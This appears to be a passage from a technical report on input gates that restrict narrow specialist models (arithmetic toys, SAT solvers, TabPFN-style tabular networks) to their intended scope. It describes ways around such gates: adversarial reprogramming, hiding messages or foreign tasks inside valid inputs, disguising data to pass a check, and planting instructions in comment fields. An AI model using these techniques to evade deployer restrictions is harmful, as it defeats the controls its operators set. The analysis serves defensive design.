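One safeguard is to translate the formal expression back into English and compare the result with the request. This should catch many forced translations, since "seven" differs noticeably from "the square root of seven". *FOL-Proof* (2026), a paper on checking translations into logic, lists several systems that use this approach. One of them, *VeriTrans* (2026), accepts a translation only if the English it produces is similar enough to the original request.

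Comparing the back-translation with the original request usually relies on another learned model, which makes its own errors. A similarity score, for example, may barely change when the word "not" disappears. Translating back can also restore an ambiguity. If a language model turns both ((3+4)*5) and (3+(4*5)) back into "three plus four times five", both will match the pupil's request perfectly. A synchronous grammar whose English is unambiguous avoids this, because it gives each expression a different sentence.

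A second safeguard is to make several translations and accept one only if they agree. The program should compare meanings where it can, because (5*(3+4)) and ((3+4)*5) are different strings for the same calculation. *SymDiag* (2026), which checks the reasoning of language models, makes two translations in different ways and treats large differences between them as a sign of ambiguity or error.

Suppose each translation is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, three translations will all be wrong only once in 1,000 requests. They will all be right 73 percent of the time, so a rule that requires all three to agree would refuse about 27 percent of legitimate requests. But translations from the same model, or from models with similar training data, often contain the same mistakes. If all three are wrong on the same requests, they will agree on a wrong translation up to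 10 percent of the time.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a checker that uses agreement between models in this way. If agreement is below a threshold, the checker reports that the text is ambiguous and doesn't give a verdict. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* advises developers to have their application then ask the user for clarification, and warns that a lower threshold lets more doubtful translations through. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckNoTranslationsFinding* describes a separate result for text from which the checker can extract nothing relevant, which is close to the "no valid translation" answer that a gate needs.

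The third safeguard is to show the user the translation and ask whether it is right. Some older results suggest this could work well. On calendar questions, the correct query was among GPT-3's five best guesses 98 percent of the time, so a user could usually have picked it from a short list. But the grammar could express all of those questions, whereas nearly half of the calendar queries that people made up freely in 2015 had no correct translation. The list would therefore also need a "none of these" option. Herzig and Berant gave their crowd workers this option when asking them to match real questions to the grammar's sentences. Parsers trained on the resulting data got 70.6 percent of real questions right, up from 51.3.

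Confirmation works only if the user can read the translation. A pupil can check a sum written in clumsy English, but few people could check a page of AlphaGeometry's code. For the LeanGeo benchmark, Song and colleagues had two experts review and correct each machine translation of the more advanced problems. Confirmation also doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, since users can approve any translation that suits them.

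### What the gate still guarantees

The gate's soundness doesn't depend on the translator, so even if the translator makes a mistake or a user manipulates it, every input that reaches the specialist is still in the generator's support. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning, makes the same argument about systems in which a language model writes formal statements for a sound checker. The checker keeps its guarantee, whereas replacing it with a learned judge would make soundness probabilistic.

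The gate can't guarantee that the input means what the user asked. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar limit for a workflow that translates computer programs into a language that a verifier can check. The paper doesn't call this end-to-end verification because not all the translations are formally verified. It recommends that users review the translated material for mistakes.

Putting a general language model in front of the specialist also brings back abilities that premise A was supposed to exclude. If a pupil asks for the square root of 49, the translator may work out the answer itself and write `7`. The gate accepts this and the specialist returns 7, so the pupil has used a system restricted to sums and products to find a square root. The deployer can limit such leaks by sending the translator's output only to the gate and showing the user only the specialist's answer.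 In the toy format, that answer is always a single number, but answers in richer formats can leak much more.

When the scope is small, it may be better to do without a translator. The homework page could have a keypad with digits, brackets, + and *, and disable any key that the grammar doesn't allow next. This is constrained decoding with the pupil in place of the language model. The pupil can see the expression while entering it, and can't enter a square root because the keypad has no key for it.

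## Out-of-scope content and tasks inside valid inputs

A pupil can use the keypad on the homework page to work out the price of three cinema tickets at 8 pounds each. The gate accepts (3*8) because a pupil doing homework would enter the same string. If the school cares what the answers are for, then Premise E, that everything in the support is within the intended scope, is false even for this tiny format.

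The school probably doesn't care about cinema tickets. The more serious worry is that someone could use a narrow format for something unlike its purpose, such as passing on a message or running a different task. This requires a valid input that carries the foreign content and something that processes it. Simple arithmetic shows that almost any format can carry foreign content, but it is much less certain that a specialist can do anything useful with it.

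### Counting what a format can carry

If a format has N valid inputs, one input can carry up to log₂ N bits, because a sender and a receiver could agree in advance what each input stands for. The toy generator can produce about 5.5 × 10¹² expressions with eight digits, so each can carry about 42 bits in its 29 characters. One such expression is just enough to encode any of the roughly 5.4 × 10¹² sequences of nine letters.

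The grammar reduces the capacity. Without it, users could choose all 29 characters freely from the toy language's 14 symbols and send 110 bits. But a rule can exclude most strings and still leave nearly all of the capacity. For example, in a legal Go position, every connected group of stones touches an empty point (Computational Complexity blog, 2006). Tromp (2016), in *Number of Go positions computed at last*, announced the exact number of legal positions on the 19×19 board, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ according to the ChessProgramming.org article *John Tromp*. One position can therefore carry about 566 bits, as much as 70 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. The rule excludes almost 99 percent of all arrangements of stones but lowers the capacity by only about 6 bits.

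| Format | Valid inputs | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp position, 10×11 | 352,716 | 18 |
| Toy expression, at most six operators | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 36 |
| Toy expression, eight digits | 5.5 × 10¹² | 42 |
| Go position, 19×19 | 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 566 |
| SimpleLogic problem | about 10³⁶⁰ | about 1,200 |
| Text field, 200 characters | 3.5 × 10³⁹⁵ | 1,314 |

These figures are for a single request, and a user can send many. Even a format with only two valid inputs can carry any message if the user sends enough of them, so a membership check can stop all messages only if it accepts just one input. A likelihood score wouldn't stop them either. The toy generator's output has an average surprisal of 16.8 bits, so in principle a sender could convey about that much per expression while sending each expression exactly as often as the generator would.

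### Why free text is the worst case

A text field has a high capacity, but its main problem is that it can carry a message in plain language. Any person or language model that reads a comment field can understand a message in it without agreeing on a code beforehand, whereas a message in a Go position is useless to anyone who doesn't know the code.

An exact gate admits free text only if the generator produces it, for instance by filling a comment field with random characters. More often, free text gets in because a looser grammar accepts any string of letters as a name. A name from a list of 100 carries fewer than 7 bits, but a 200-letter "name" carries 940 and can be a whole sentence without spaces. Quoted strings in database queries raise the same problem. (An overloaded field is a milder case, because its second meaning is at least one that the designer chose.)

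### Giving an image classifier a new task

The best-known evidence that a fixed model can process out-of-scope content comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories and made them do other tasks without changing their weights.

One task was to count the white squares in a small image. The first ten ImageNet categories stood for the numbers 1 to 10, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The researchers put each small image in the middle of a large frame, then adjusted the frame's pixels until the network gave the right category as often as possible. The finished frame, called an adversarial program, is the same for every image. The other tasks were to recognise handwritten digits and to classify the images in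 CIFAR-10, which are small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the networks. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Squares | Digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
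| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

Shuffling the pixels removes any resemblance between a digit and a photograph, but it hardly affected the results, so the attack doesn't depend on the new task being similar to the old one. Training Inception V3 to resist ordinary adversarial images didn't protect it from this attack.

Most untrained networks, which have random weights, did far worse. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, but they also suspected that the random weights were badly scaled. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that scaling explains much of the difference. They left the weights random but used a batch of random images to set the layers that keep a network's internal signals at a reasonable size. Six untrained networks then recognised 72 to 92 percent of the digits.

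This weakens the protection that premise A seems to offer. Even if a specialist's training data contains nothing about a foreign task, attackers may still be able to use the model for that task, because they can use even random weights, which contain nothing about it either.

### Why the network must be nonlinear

An adversarial program can't give a linear model a new task. Suppose the model's score is u·x + v·θ, where x is the small image, θ is the program, and u and v are fixed weights. The program is the same for every image, so v·θ is a constant. The program can make one answer more likely for all images but can't change how the score depends on the image.

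Most modern networks contain units like those in the ACAS Xu networks, which output zero unless their input is positive. If the image contributes between −1 and 1 to such a unit's input, setting the constant to −5 keeps the unit at zero for every image, while setting it to 0 lets the unit respond to some images and not others. The program can therefore determine which units take part in the computation.

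Englert and Lazić turn this into a theorem about networks with one layer of k such units and d inputs:

N(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

All the weights are random, and k is at most d. The new task is to tell apart noisy copies of two opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube. The proof builds a program as follows:

1. Call a unit helpful if it pushes the output towards the right answer for whichever corner it responds to, and unhelpful otherwise. About half the units are helpful by chance.
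2. Because there are no more units than inputs, the vectors wⱼ are linearly independent with probability 1. A single program can therefore give every unit any constant the attacker wants.
3. Give the helpful units a constant of zero and the unhelpful ones a large negative constant, which suppresses most of their output.

The helpful units then dominate. The expected accuracy approaches 100 percent as d grows, provided that the cube doesn't grow too fast with d and the task doesn't get too noisy.

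They also prove that training can make reprogramming fail. Their example is a network trained for a very long time on two easily separated classes of data. In the limit, every unit that still has any effect points in one of only two directions, so a program has very little to choose from. However the attacker assigns the two labels in advance, no program does much better than guessing for half of all possible directions of the new task.

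### Narrow models and discrete inputs

A specialist behind a gate differs from these image classifiers in at least two ways. It learned a narrower task, and the attacker can't adjust its input freely. For example, the toy language has no number between 3 and 4, whereas a pixel can get slightly brighter. The theorem also assumes that the program can be any list of real numbers.

Some evidence suggests that narrow training makes a network harder to reprogram. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) attacked AlexNet networks trained on different data. A program made the network trained on ImageNet recognise 90.1 percent of ordinary handwritten digits, compared with 21.8 percent for the network trained on handwritten Chinese digits, even though Chinese digits look much more like ordinary digits than ImageNet's photographs do. They suggest that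 a network learns only a simple function from a small, simple dataset, so no single change to the input can steer many different images. That argument may not apply to a specialist like AlphaGeometry's language model, which learned from 100 million varied theorems.

The closest experiments with discrete inputs used text classifiers. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, trained small networks from scratch on narrow tasks, such as classifying surnames by language or questions by answer type. The adversarial program was a lookup table that replaced each symbol of the new task's input with one from the network's own vocabulary, chosen according to the surrounding input symbols.

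Attackers who could use the weights of surname classifiers got them to sort questions correctly 95 to 98 percent of the time. When the attackers could see only the labels the classifiers returned, the three types of network scored 69, 71 and 95 percent. A very small network trained directly on the questions scored 84 percent, so in two of those three cases the attackers would have done better using the small network.

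An exact gate would probably have stopped these attacks. In one example, the program turned the surname Murphy into "world live exp city What university All is off". The classifier labelled this as a question about a location, which the attack used to stand for Scottish. Every word is in the vocabulary, but no grammar of English questions would generate the string. Neekhara and colleagues didn't look for programs that produce only well-formed text, and that constraint would leave an attacker much less freedom.

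No one seems to have published an experiment that tries to reprogram a specialist trained from scratch on a generator's output, using inputs that pass an exact grammar check. Experiments on reusing what specialists have learned usually change the model's weights. For example, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes small transformers trained on tasks like matching brackets to do tasks like addition and sorting.

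### A logic specialist that colours graphs

The nearest case involved the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) and was not an attack. SAT asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be rewritten as a SAT problem, including many scheduling and code-breaking problems.

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network, NeuroSAT, from scratch on formulas from a single random generator, labelled only with whether each had a solution. They then tested it on formulas that encoded puzzles about small graphs, each with ten points and about 17 connections, such as colouring the points so that no two connected points match. NeuroSAT solved 85 percent of the 4,888 solvable puzzles, although its training data contained no puzzles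 about graphs.

A gate that checked only the format would have admitted all of these formulas, while an exact gate would have rejected some. For example, colouring ten points with five colours takes 50 variables in the usual encoding, and the training formulas had at most 40. But an exact gate would need a lot of computation, because it would have to solve SAT problems. The generator adds random clauses until the formula has no solution, then reverses one sign in the last clause to make a solvable partner. It can therefore produce a solvable formula only if reversing one sign would make that formula unsolvable, and checking this means solving SAT problems.

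Other SAT networks give mixed results:

- *DeepSAT* (2022) describes a network that also trained only on random formulas, with 3 to 10 variables. It solved between 92 and 99 percent of four kinds of graph puzzle.
- Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, tested two types of network on formulas from seven generators. Networks trained on one generator's formulas mostly did badly on the others', but those trained with NeuroSAT's generator transferred better.
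- *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) includes formulas that ask for a few bits of a message, given its scrambled form under the cryptographic function SHA-1. A relative of NeuroSAT got almost none of them right. The formulas carry a code-breaking task, but the network can't do it.

NeuroSAT probably transfers well because Selsam and colleagues designed its generator to keep the network from relying on crude statistics. The generator produces formulas in pairs that differ by a single sign but have opposite answers. Removing shortcuts should help with premise C. But a network that has learned to solve SAT can solve any problem people write as SAT, which counts against premise E.

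### When foreign content is inert

Most out-of-scope content in a valid input has no effect because nothing that receives it can decode it. For example, if a toy expression stands for a nine-letter word in someone's private code, the specialist still only computes the expression's value.

Under premise C, the specialist gives the right answer on every valid input, so an attacker can get only right answers to the original task. The attacker can then make it do a foreign task only by restating that task as the original one. Little besides shopping bills can be restated as sums and products, but an enormous range of problems can be restated as SAT. If premise C fails, the attacker can also look for a foreign task among the specialist's wrong answers, as the attacks on classifiers do with inputs that have no right answer. A deployer should therefore consider what else people could express as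 the specialist's task, even if the specialist never makes a mistake.

The content stops being inert if it reaches a model or person that can decode it. A general model, such as a fine-tuned language model behind the gate (where premise A fails) or an assistant that summarises the specialist's logs, might follow an instruction in a comment field. A person could read the content in the specialist's output. For example, a logic specialist that repeats the names from a problem in its answer would pass on whatever someone wrote in place of a name, even if it didn't understand the text.

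### Narrowing the fields and the answers

Removing free fields is the most useful remedy because it removes the content that needs no code. The designer can delete comments, replace names with a fixed list, and limit numbers to the range the task needs. This also leaves less room for an adversarial program. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the frame around the digits, accuracy for the ImageNet version of AlexNet fell from 90.1 to 76.5 percent. That is still far above guessing, so a smaller field weakens reprogramming but doesn't prevent it.

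Rewriting inputs in canonical form removes content that depends on arbitrary choices, such as spacing or the order of terms. It can leave most of the capacity in place:

- If the gate always puts the two sides of each sum or product in a standard order, an eight-digit expression loses at most 7 of its 42 bits, one for each operator.
- If it treats rotations, reflections and colour swaps of a Go position as the same, the number of positions falls by a factor of roughly 16, according to Tromp. That removes 4 bits out of 566.

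Canonical form also doesn't remove a task that is part of the problem itself. By design, NeuroSAT's output doesn't depend on variable names or on the order of variables and clauses, so a message hidden in those choices would be lost, but a graph puzzle encoded in the problem would remain. The gate could also replace every expression with the simplest one of equal value, but then it would have to do the specialist's arithmetic.

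Restricting the output range limits how much information a user can get back. An eight-digit toy expression can have a value of up to 43,046,721, which carries about 25 bits. If the page shows only results up to 1,000, as the school intends, an answer carries at most 10 bits.

If a model returns its scores as well as its top label, users can repurpose it for tasks with more possible answers than it has labels. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) made an image classifier sort Wikipedia articles into 14 topics using its scores for only three labels. It was right 96.3 percent of the time, because three precise numbers can easily distinguish 14 topics. If it had returned only the name of the highest-scoring of those three labels, one request could have distinguished at most three topics, so at most about 21 percent of the answers could have been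 right if the topics were equally common.

Even if each answer is narrow, a user can combine the answers to several requests. Three requests with three possible labels each have 27 possible results, enough for 14 topics if the attacker can find a suitable program for each request. Selsam and colleagues read NeuroSAT's solutions from its internal state, which a deployer would keep private. But if the yes-or-no answers are reliable, a user could recover a solution by fixing one variable at a time and asking whether the formula can still be solved, which takes about one request per variable. A deployer who relies on narrow answers therefore also has to limit each user's number of requests.

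## How a broader generator weakens the check

A designer can nearly satisfy premise E, that everything in the support is in scope, by using a small grammar. But many useful specialists are trained on data from much broader generators. An exact check rejects fewer inputs when the generator is broad, and for the broadest generators it rejects none.

### Measuring what a check refuses

The strength of a check is the share of some reference set of inputs that it refuses:

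strength = P(x is outside the support), for x drawn from the reference set.

Enlarging the generator's support may reduce the number of inputs the check refuses, but can't increase it. Any input outside the larger support is also outside the smaller one, so a check against the smaller support would refuse it too.

The number means little unless we know the reference set. Suppose the school extends the toy grammar from single digits to whole numbers up to 99, so pupils can enter (12+3). The table gives the strength of an exact check before and after this change.

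| Reference set | Digits only | Numbers up to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random six-character strings of toy symbols | 100% | 99.95% |
| Requests in English | 100% | 100% |
| Sums of two whole numbers up to 99 | 99% | 0% |
| Products of two such numbers with a result above 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The extension barely weakens the gate against random strings or English requests. It also stops the gate from refusing ordinary homework sums, as the school wanted. But it lets in every product above 1,000, such as (99*99), which the school doesn't want. The gate could multiply the numbers and refuse large results, but then it would be doing the calculation meant for the specialist.

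### From single puzzles to whole classes of problem

The Reasoning Core suite, by Lacombe and colleagues, is deliberately broad. It has fewer families of tasks than the older Reasoning Gym suite (28 compared with more than 100), but each one covers far more. Reasoning Gym includes the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two planning problems with fixed rules. Reasoning Core instead generates the rules at random, so its planning tasks cover all of STRIPS, a standard format that describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. Its logic tasks use full first-order logic, and its parsing tasks come with randomly generated grammars.

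The generator is broad because narrow training transfers badly. There is evidence that models trained on one planning domain, such as stacking blocks, fail on minor variations of it.

A gate for the Tower of Hanoi would reject every planning problem that isn't about discs and pegs, but a gate for random STRIPS domains can check only a problem's format, vocabulary and size. A delivery schedule and the steps of a burglary can both be written in that form with neutral labels for the actions. The parsing tasks are broader still. Any string fits some grammar, so if the grammars really are arbitrary, the gate can check that a string fits the grammar supplied with it but can't rule out any string in advance.

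### How a prior-fitted network learns

Generators of synthetic tables are broader again. They train prior-fitted networks, which make predictions on real tables without retraining. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, introduced the best-known one. For half of its training tables, the generator works as follows (the other half come from random neural networks):

1. Draw a random causal model. This is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a random function and some random noise. Simpler graphs are more likely.
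2. Choose some of the variables as the table's columns and another as the target to predict.
3. For each row, draw new noise and compute the variables in order, from causes to effects.
4. Cut the target's range at random points to turn its values into classes.

For example, a causal model might draw A at random and then compute B = 2A + noise and C = A² + noise. The generator might use B and C as columns and A as the target, with values above 0.3 labeled "high". If A is 0.5 and the two noise values are 0.1 and −0.05, the row is B = 1.1, C = 0.2, class "high". The target here is a cause of the columns, but it can also be an effect.

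The generator then hides the classes of some rows. The network receives the remaining rows with their classes, D, and has to predict the class y of a hidden row from its columns x. Training minimises

L(θ) = E[−log q(y | x, D)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, q is the probability the network gives to the right class, and the average runs over all the tables that the generator could produce. Memorising rules doesn't help, because each table has a new one. The network has to learn how to infer a rule from labelled rows. The ideal prediction is an average over all causal models, weighted by how probable each was to begin with and how well it explains the labelled rows.

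Hollmann and colleagues trained their network on about 9.2 million tables in 20 hours on eight graphics processors. A user might give it 800 past loans with known outcomes and ten new loans. The network processes them all together and predicts the ten outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. On 18 small datasets of real numbers, it took less than a second on average and did about as well as the best automated systems did in an hour.

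### A million rows on any subject

The company Prior Labs now develops TabPFN. The table shows how the recommended size limits have grown, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 or 11 million |
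| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Some competing models also learn from real tables, so premise A is false for them. But synthetic tables alone are enough for excellent results. TabPFN-3 learned only from synthetic data, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). So did the two open models in Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026). On TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 real datasets, the larger model, Seldon (213 million parameters), ranked fourth of 109 entries, and the smaller one (27 million) ranked seventh.

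Neuralk-AI also tested the models on invented tables designed to make them fail. Both models predicted whether the sum of eight bits was odd or even as accurately as the random errors in the labels allowed, which most rival models couldn't do. With 200 classes instead of a few, Seldon lost 14 percent of its accuracy relative to the best possible.

Larger size limits weaken a format check. Neuralk-AI's collection of 124 real datasets has a median of 3,996 rows, and no dataset has more than 150,000 rows or 1,776 columns. A check that used the original TabPFN's size limits would reject at least half of these datasets, while one that used TabPFN-3.5's row and column limits would reject none.

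The 124 datasets cover finance, telecoms, agriculture, biology and many other subjects, and a format check can't tell them apart. People can put almost any subject into a table:

- **Chemistry:** Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties*, described each molecule by a list of numbers. With numbers from a network trained on molecules, TabPFN was best or statistically tied for best on 50 of 58 tasks. The method also worked well for fuels and polymers. *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies TabPFN to 157 laboratory tests of molecules.
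- **Images:** In one benchmark that Prior Labs used, an image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a standard compression reduces the list to 30 columns.
- **Simulations:** Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gave TabPFN the outputs of scientific simulators as rows and used its internal state to help infer the simulators' settings.

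The network doesn't need to have learned any chemistry for this, because the user supplies the facts in the labelled rows. Premise A therefore restricts a prior-fitted network much less than it restricts the toy specialist. The network may predict toxicity well from a few hundred measured examples, even though its training data contained no toxic molecules.

The input format does little to help a deployer restrict such a model to credit scoring. The gate can limit the number of rows, columns and classes (TabPFN-3 allows at most 160 classes), but these limits only restrict the table's size. If the gate sees only numbers, a table of molecules can look much like a table of loans.

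An exact check might refuse more tables, but it would have to determine whether any causal model in the generator's range could have produced each one. Neuralk-AI's generator also discards tables whose target can't be predicted from the other columns. To apply the same filter, the gate would have to try to predict the target before passing the table to the specialist.

### A little noise makes everything possible

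TabPFN's generator gives every variable in a causal model its own noise. If that noise follows a bell curve, any table of numbers within the generator's size limits has a probability density above zero, so an exact check could reject a table only for its size.

The same thing happens to any generator that sometimes produces arbitrary output. Suppose that with a small probability ε, the generator draws from a distribution U that gives every string some probability. If p(x) is the original probability of string x, the new one is

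p′(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εU(x) ≥ εU(x) > 0.

If the generator is changed to produce an arbitrary string with probability ε, every string is in its support, so the strength of the check falls to zero for every reference set, however small ε is. A small ε hardly changes the training data. If ε is one in a million, a million-line training file will contain about one arbitrary string.

The gate then has to rely on likelihood scores, with all their problems. Suppose U picks a length n, with probability one half for n = 1, one quarter for n = 2 and so on, and then chooses each of the n toy symbols at random. With ε at one in a million, (12+3) has a probability of about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost the same as that of a genuine expression with eight digits. Any threshold high enough to exclude (12+3) will also exclude every genuine expression with nine or more digits, about 7 percent of the generator's output.

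If the noise is a separate step, the designer can avoid this by checking inputs against the generator without that step. This works for the toy grammar but not for tables. Without noise, the causal model above would make C exactly a quarter of B² in every row, and almost no real table has columns related that exactly. The generator adds noise because real data is noisy, and a gate that left it out would reject nearly every table people want to use.

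Limiting the noise to a fixed range would restore a boundary. But the designer would have to choose the range, and a range wide enough for real data would exclude little.

### Programs drawn at random

The broadest generators run random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Their machine has seven simple instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing the value in a cell, jumping to another part of the program and printing. They trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output.

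Without a limit on steps or length, the support contains every finite string of the machine's symbols, because for each string the generator has some chance of drawing a program that prints it. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a random program could in principle produce a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare, though this is extremely unlikely. Since every string is in the support, a membership check has zero strength against any reference set written in those symbols.

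The limits used in practice exclude some long strings, but probably no short ones. The machine has 17 output symbols. A program can print any one of them in at most 17 steps, by changing a cell's value up to 16 times and then printing it. A thousand steps are therefore enough to print any string of 58 symbols, if the program can be long enough.

Making relevant programs more common doesn't strengthen the check. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the generator remains universal under any computable distribution over programs, as long as every possible opening of a program has a nonzero probability and the probability of any particular program approaches zero as it gets longer. They used such a distribution to make interesting programs 137 times as common. A designer could favour programs related to the intended scope in the same way, but the support would still contain everything else.

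The gate also cannot use an exact likelihood. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs whose output begins with it, and no algorithm can compute this sum in general. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an earlier argument that no computable approximation keeps any of the exact method's optimality properties. With limits on steps and length, the sum is computable in principle, but it has far too many terms to add up in practice.

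A network trained on a universal generator isn't competent on every sequence the generator can produce. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyses networks that only approximate the ideal predictor. Suppose a network's loss is 0.01 bits above the ideal, averaged over the generator's output, and a certain opening occurs once in a million sequences. The network's next 10,000 predictions after that opening could be coin tosses, because they would add at most one bit of loss each, or 0.01 bits when averaged over all sequences. Someone who used the network only on sequences with that opening would get 10,000 useless predictions.

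The guarantee is stronger when the tasks people bring aren't much rarer in training than in use, as with the density-ratio bound. But the more kinds of task a generator covers, the rarer most of them must be in its training data. A broader generator therefore makes premise C harder to establish, as well as premise E. In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, transformers trained on random programs did only slightly better than guessing on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

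### Why designers add breadth anyway

Designers broaden their generators because narrow ones produce models that do badly on real inputs. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same small network on 40,000 tables from each of several generators and measuring its performance on 52 real classification datasets from two collections. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

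| Generator | TabArena | OpenML |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TabICLv2, a later rival | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Five kinds of mechanism | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus strong irregularities | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Several kinds mixed within each table | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Both kinds of table, plus strong irregularities | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The "mechanisms" include neural networks, decision trees and time series. The irregularities include missing values, extreme outliers and randomly altered labels. With everything else equal, more varied generators did much better. These scores don't show how good the original TabPFN was, since it trained on more than 200 times as many tables.

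In the last row, combining the most varied mechanisms with the strongest irregularities gave no improvement on TabArena and a slightly worse result on OpenML, which suggests a limit to broadening the generator. Bouadi and colleagues think that 40,000 tables were too few for the network to learn so much variety, and expect the combination to perform best with more training. If they're right, people will build still broader generators as computing gets cheaper.

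Many of these additions also weaken the check. For example, if the generator may change any label at random, any combination of labels is possible. Real tables have such irregularities, so a generator that leaves them out produces less realistic tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between synthetic tables and real loans can make predictions less accurate and their probabilities less reliable.

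### Many narrow generators with a gate each

A deployer could replace one broad generator with many narrow ones, each with its own specialist and gate. Some evidence suggests that narrow specialists work better. In *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to fill in missing values, varying only the part of the generator that decides which values go missing. One version removes values at random, for instance, while another removes readings outside a sensor's range. The resulting specialists beat 14 established methods on the patterns of missing values they were trained for.

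Attempts to train one network on several patterns of missing values failed. When trained on the patterns one after another, the network forgot the earlier ones, and when trained on a mix, it concentrated on one of them. But a network trained only on values missing at random did reasonably well on all 11 patterns tested.

The gates can't determine which specialist should receive a request if their supports overlap. A generator that removes each value independently at random could produce any pattern of gaps, so its gate would accept every table meant for the other specialists. Feitelberg and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to tell from the data alone whether the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. The user has to know why the values are missing and choose the specialist accordingly.

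Choosing the wrong generator can make the answer completely wrong. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes prior-fitted networks that estimate the effect of an action, such as giving a drug. Suppose half the patients in a table took a drug, and 70 percent of them recovered, compared with 30 percent of the others. One generator might produce this table because the drug works, and another because the drug has no effect but only patients with mild illness took it. If the table doesn't record how ill the patients were, the two generators can produce exactly the same data. The drug's true effect is 40 percentage points under the first generator and zero under the second, and no gate or router can determine from the table which generator applies.

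When routing is possible, the combined system accepts anything that at least one gate accepts, so it can't be stronger than its weakest gate. If each of a thousand gates refuses 99.9 percent of some reference set, the combined system might refuse anywhere from 99.9 percent of it to none of it, depending on how much the gates' supports overlap.

The union can still be much smaller than the support of one broad generator. Suppose the school replaces the toy specialist with one for sums and one for products. Together, their gates accept one in 64 of the toy grammar's expressions with eight digits, because they reject every expression that contains both operators. But a pupil who wants ((3+4)*2) can request (3+4) and then use the answer in a second request, if the grammar allows a number as large as that answer.

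Narrow gates work best when the deployer, not the user, decides which one applies. A bank could give its loan officers access only to a credit specialist, whose generator produces tables with fixed columns for age, income and debt, each with a realistic range. That gate would reject an ordinary table of molecules. Someone could still get past it by rescaling the molecular measurements to look like ages and incomes, but a specialist trained only on credit tables might then predict badly.

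## What learned detectors and output checks add

When an exact membership check takes too much computation or rejects too few inputs, a deployer can train a detector to spot unfamiliar inputs, or check the model's answers instead. A membership check's guarantee covers every accepted input, even one chosen by an attacker. Guarantees for learned detectors usually concern averages over many inputs and depend on assumptions about inputs that nobody has seen yet. Unlike a membership check, an output check can sometimes guarantee that an answer is correct.

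### Learning a detector from samples alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2022 conference paper on when a detector can be learned at all. The training samples come only from the in-scope distribution, but in use, inputs come from a mixture of that distribution and an unknown one. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training sample grows, whichever pair of distributions the inputs come from.

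If the distributions of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs may overlap, detection is not learnable. Suppose pupils doing homework, who are in scope, and people pricing cinema tickets, who are not, both send (3*8). A gate makes fewer errors by accepting this input if most senders are pupils and refusing it if most are pricing tickets. The training sample contains only in-scope inputs, so it can't show which group is larger.

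Ruling out overlap often isn't enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of candidate rules that have a finite VC dimension and no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line, because a threshold can put a single point on either side but can't put the left of two points above it and the right one below. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

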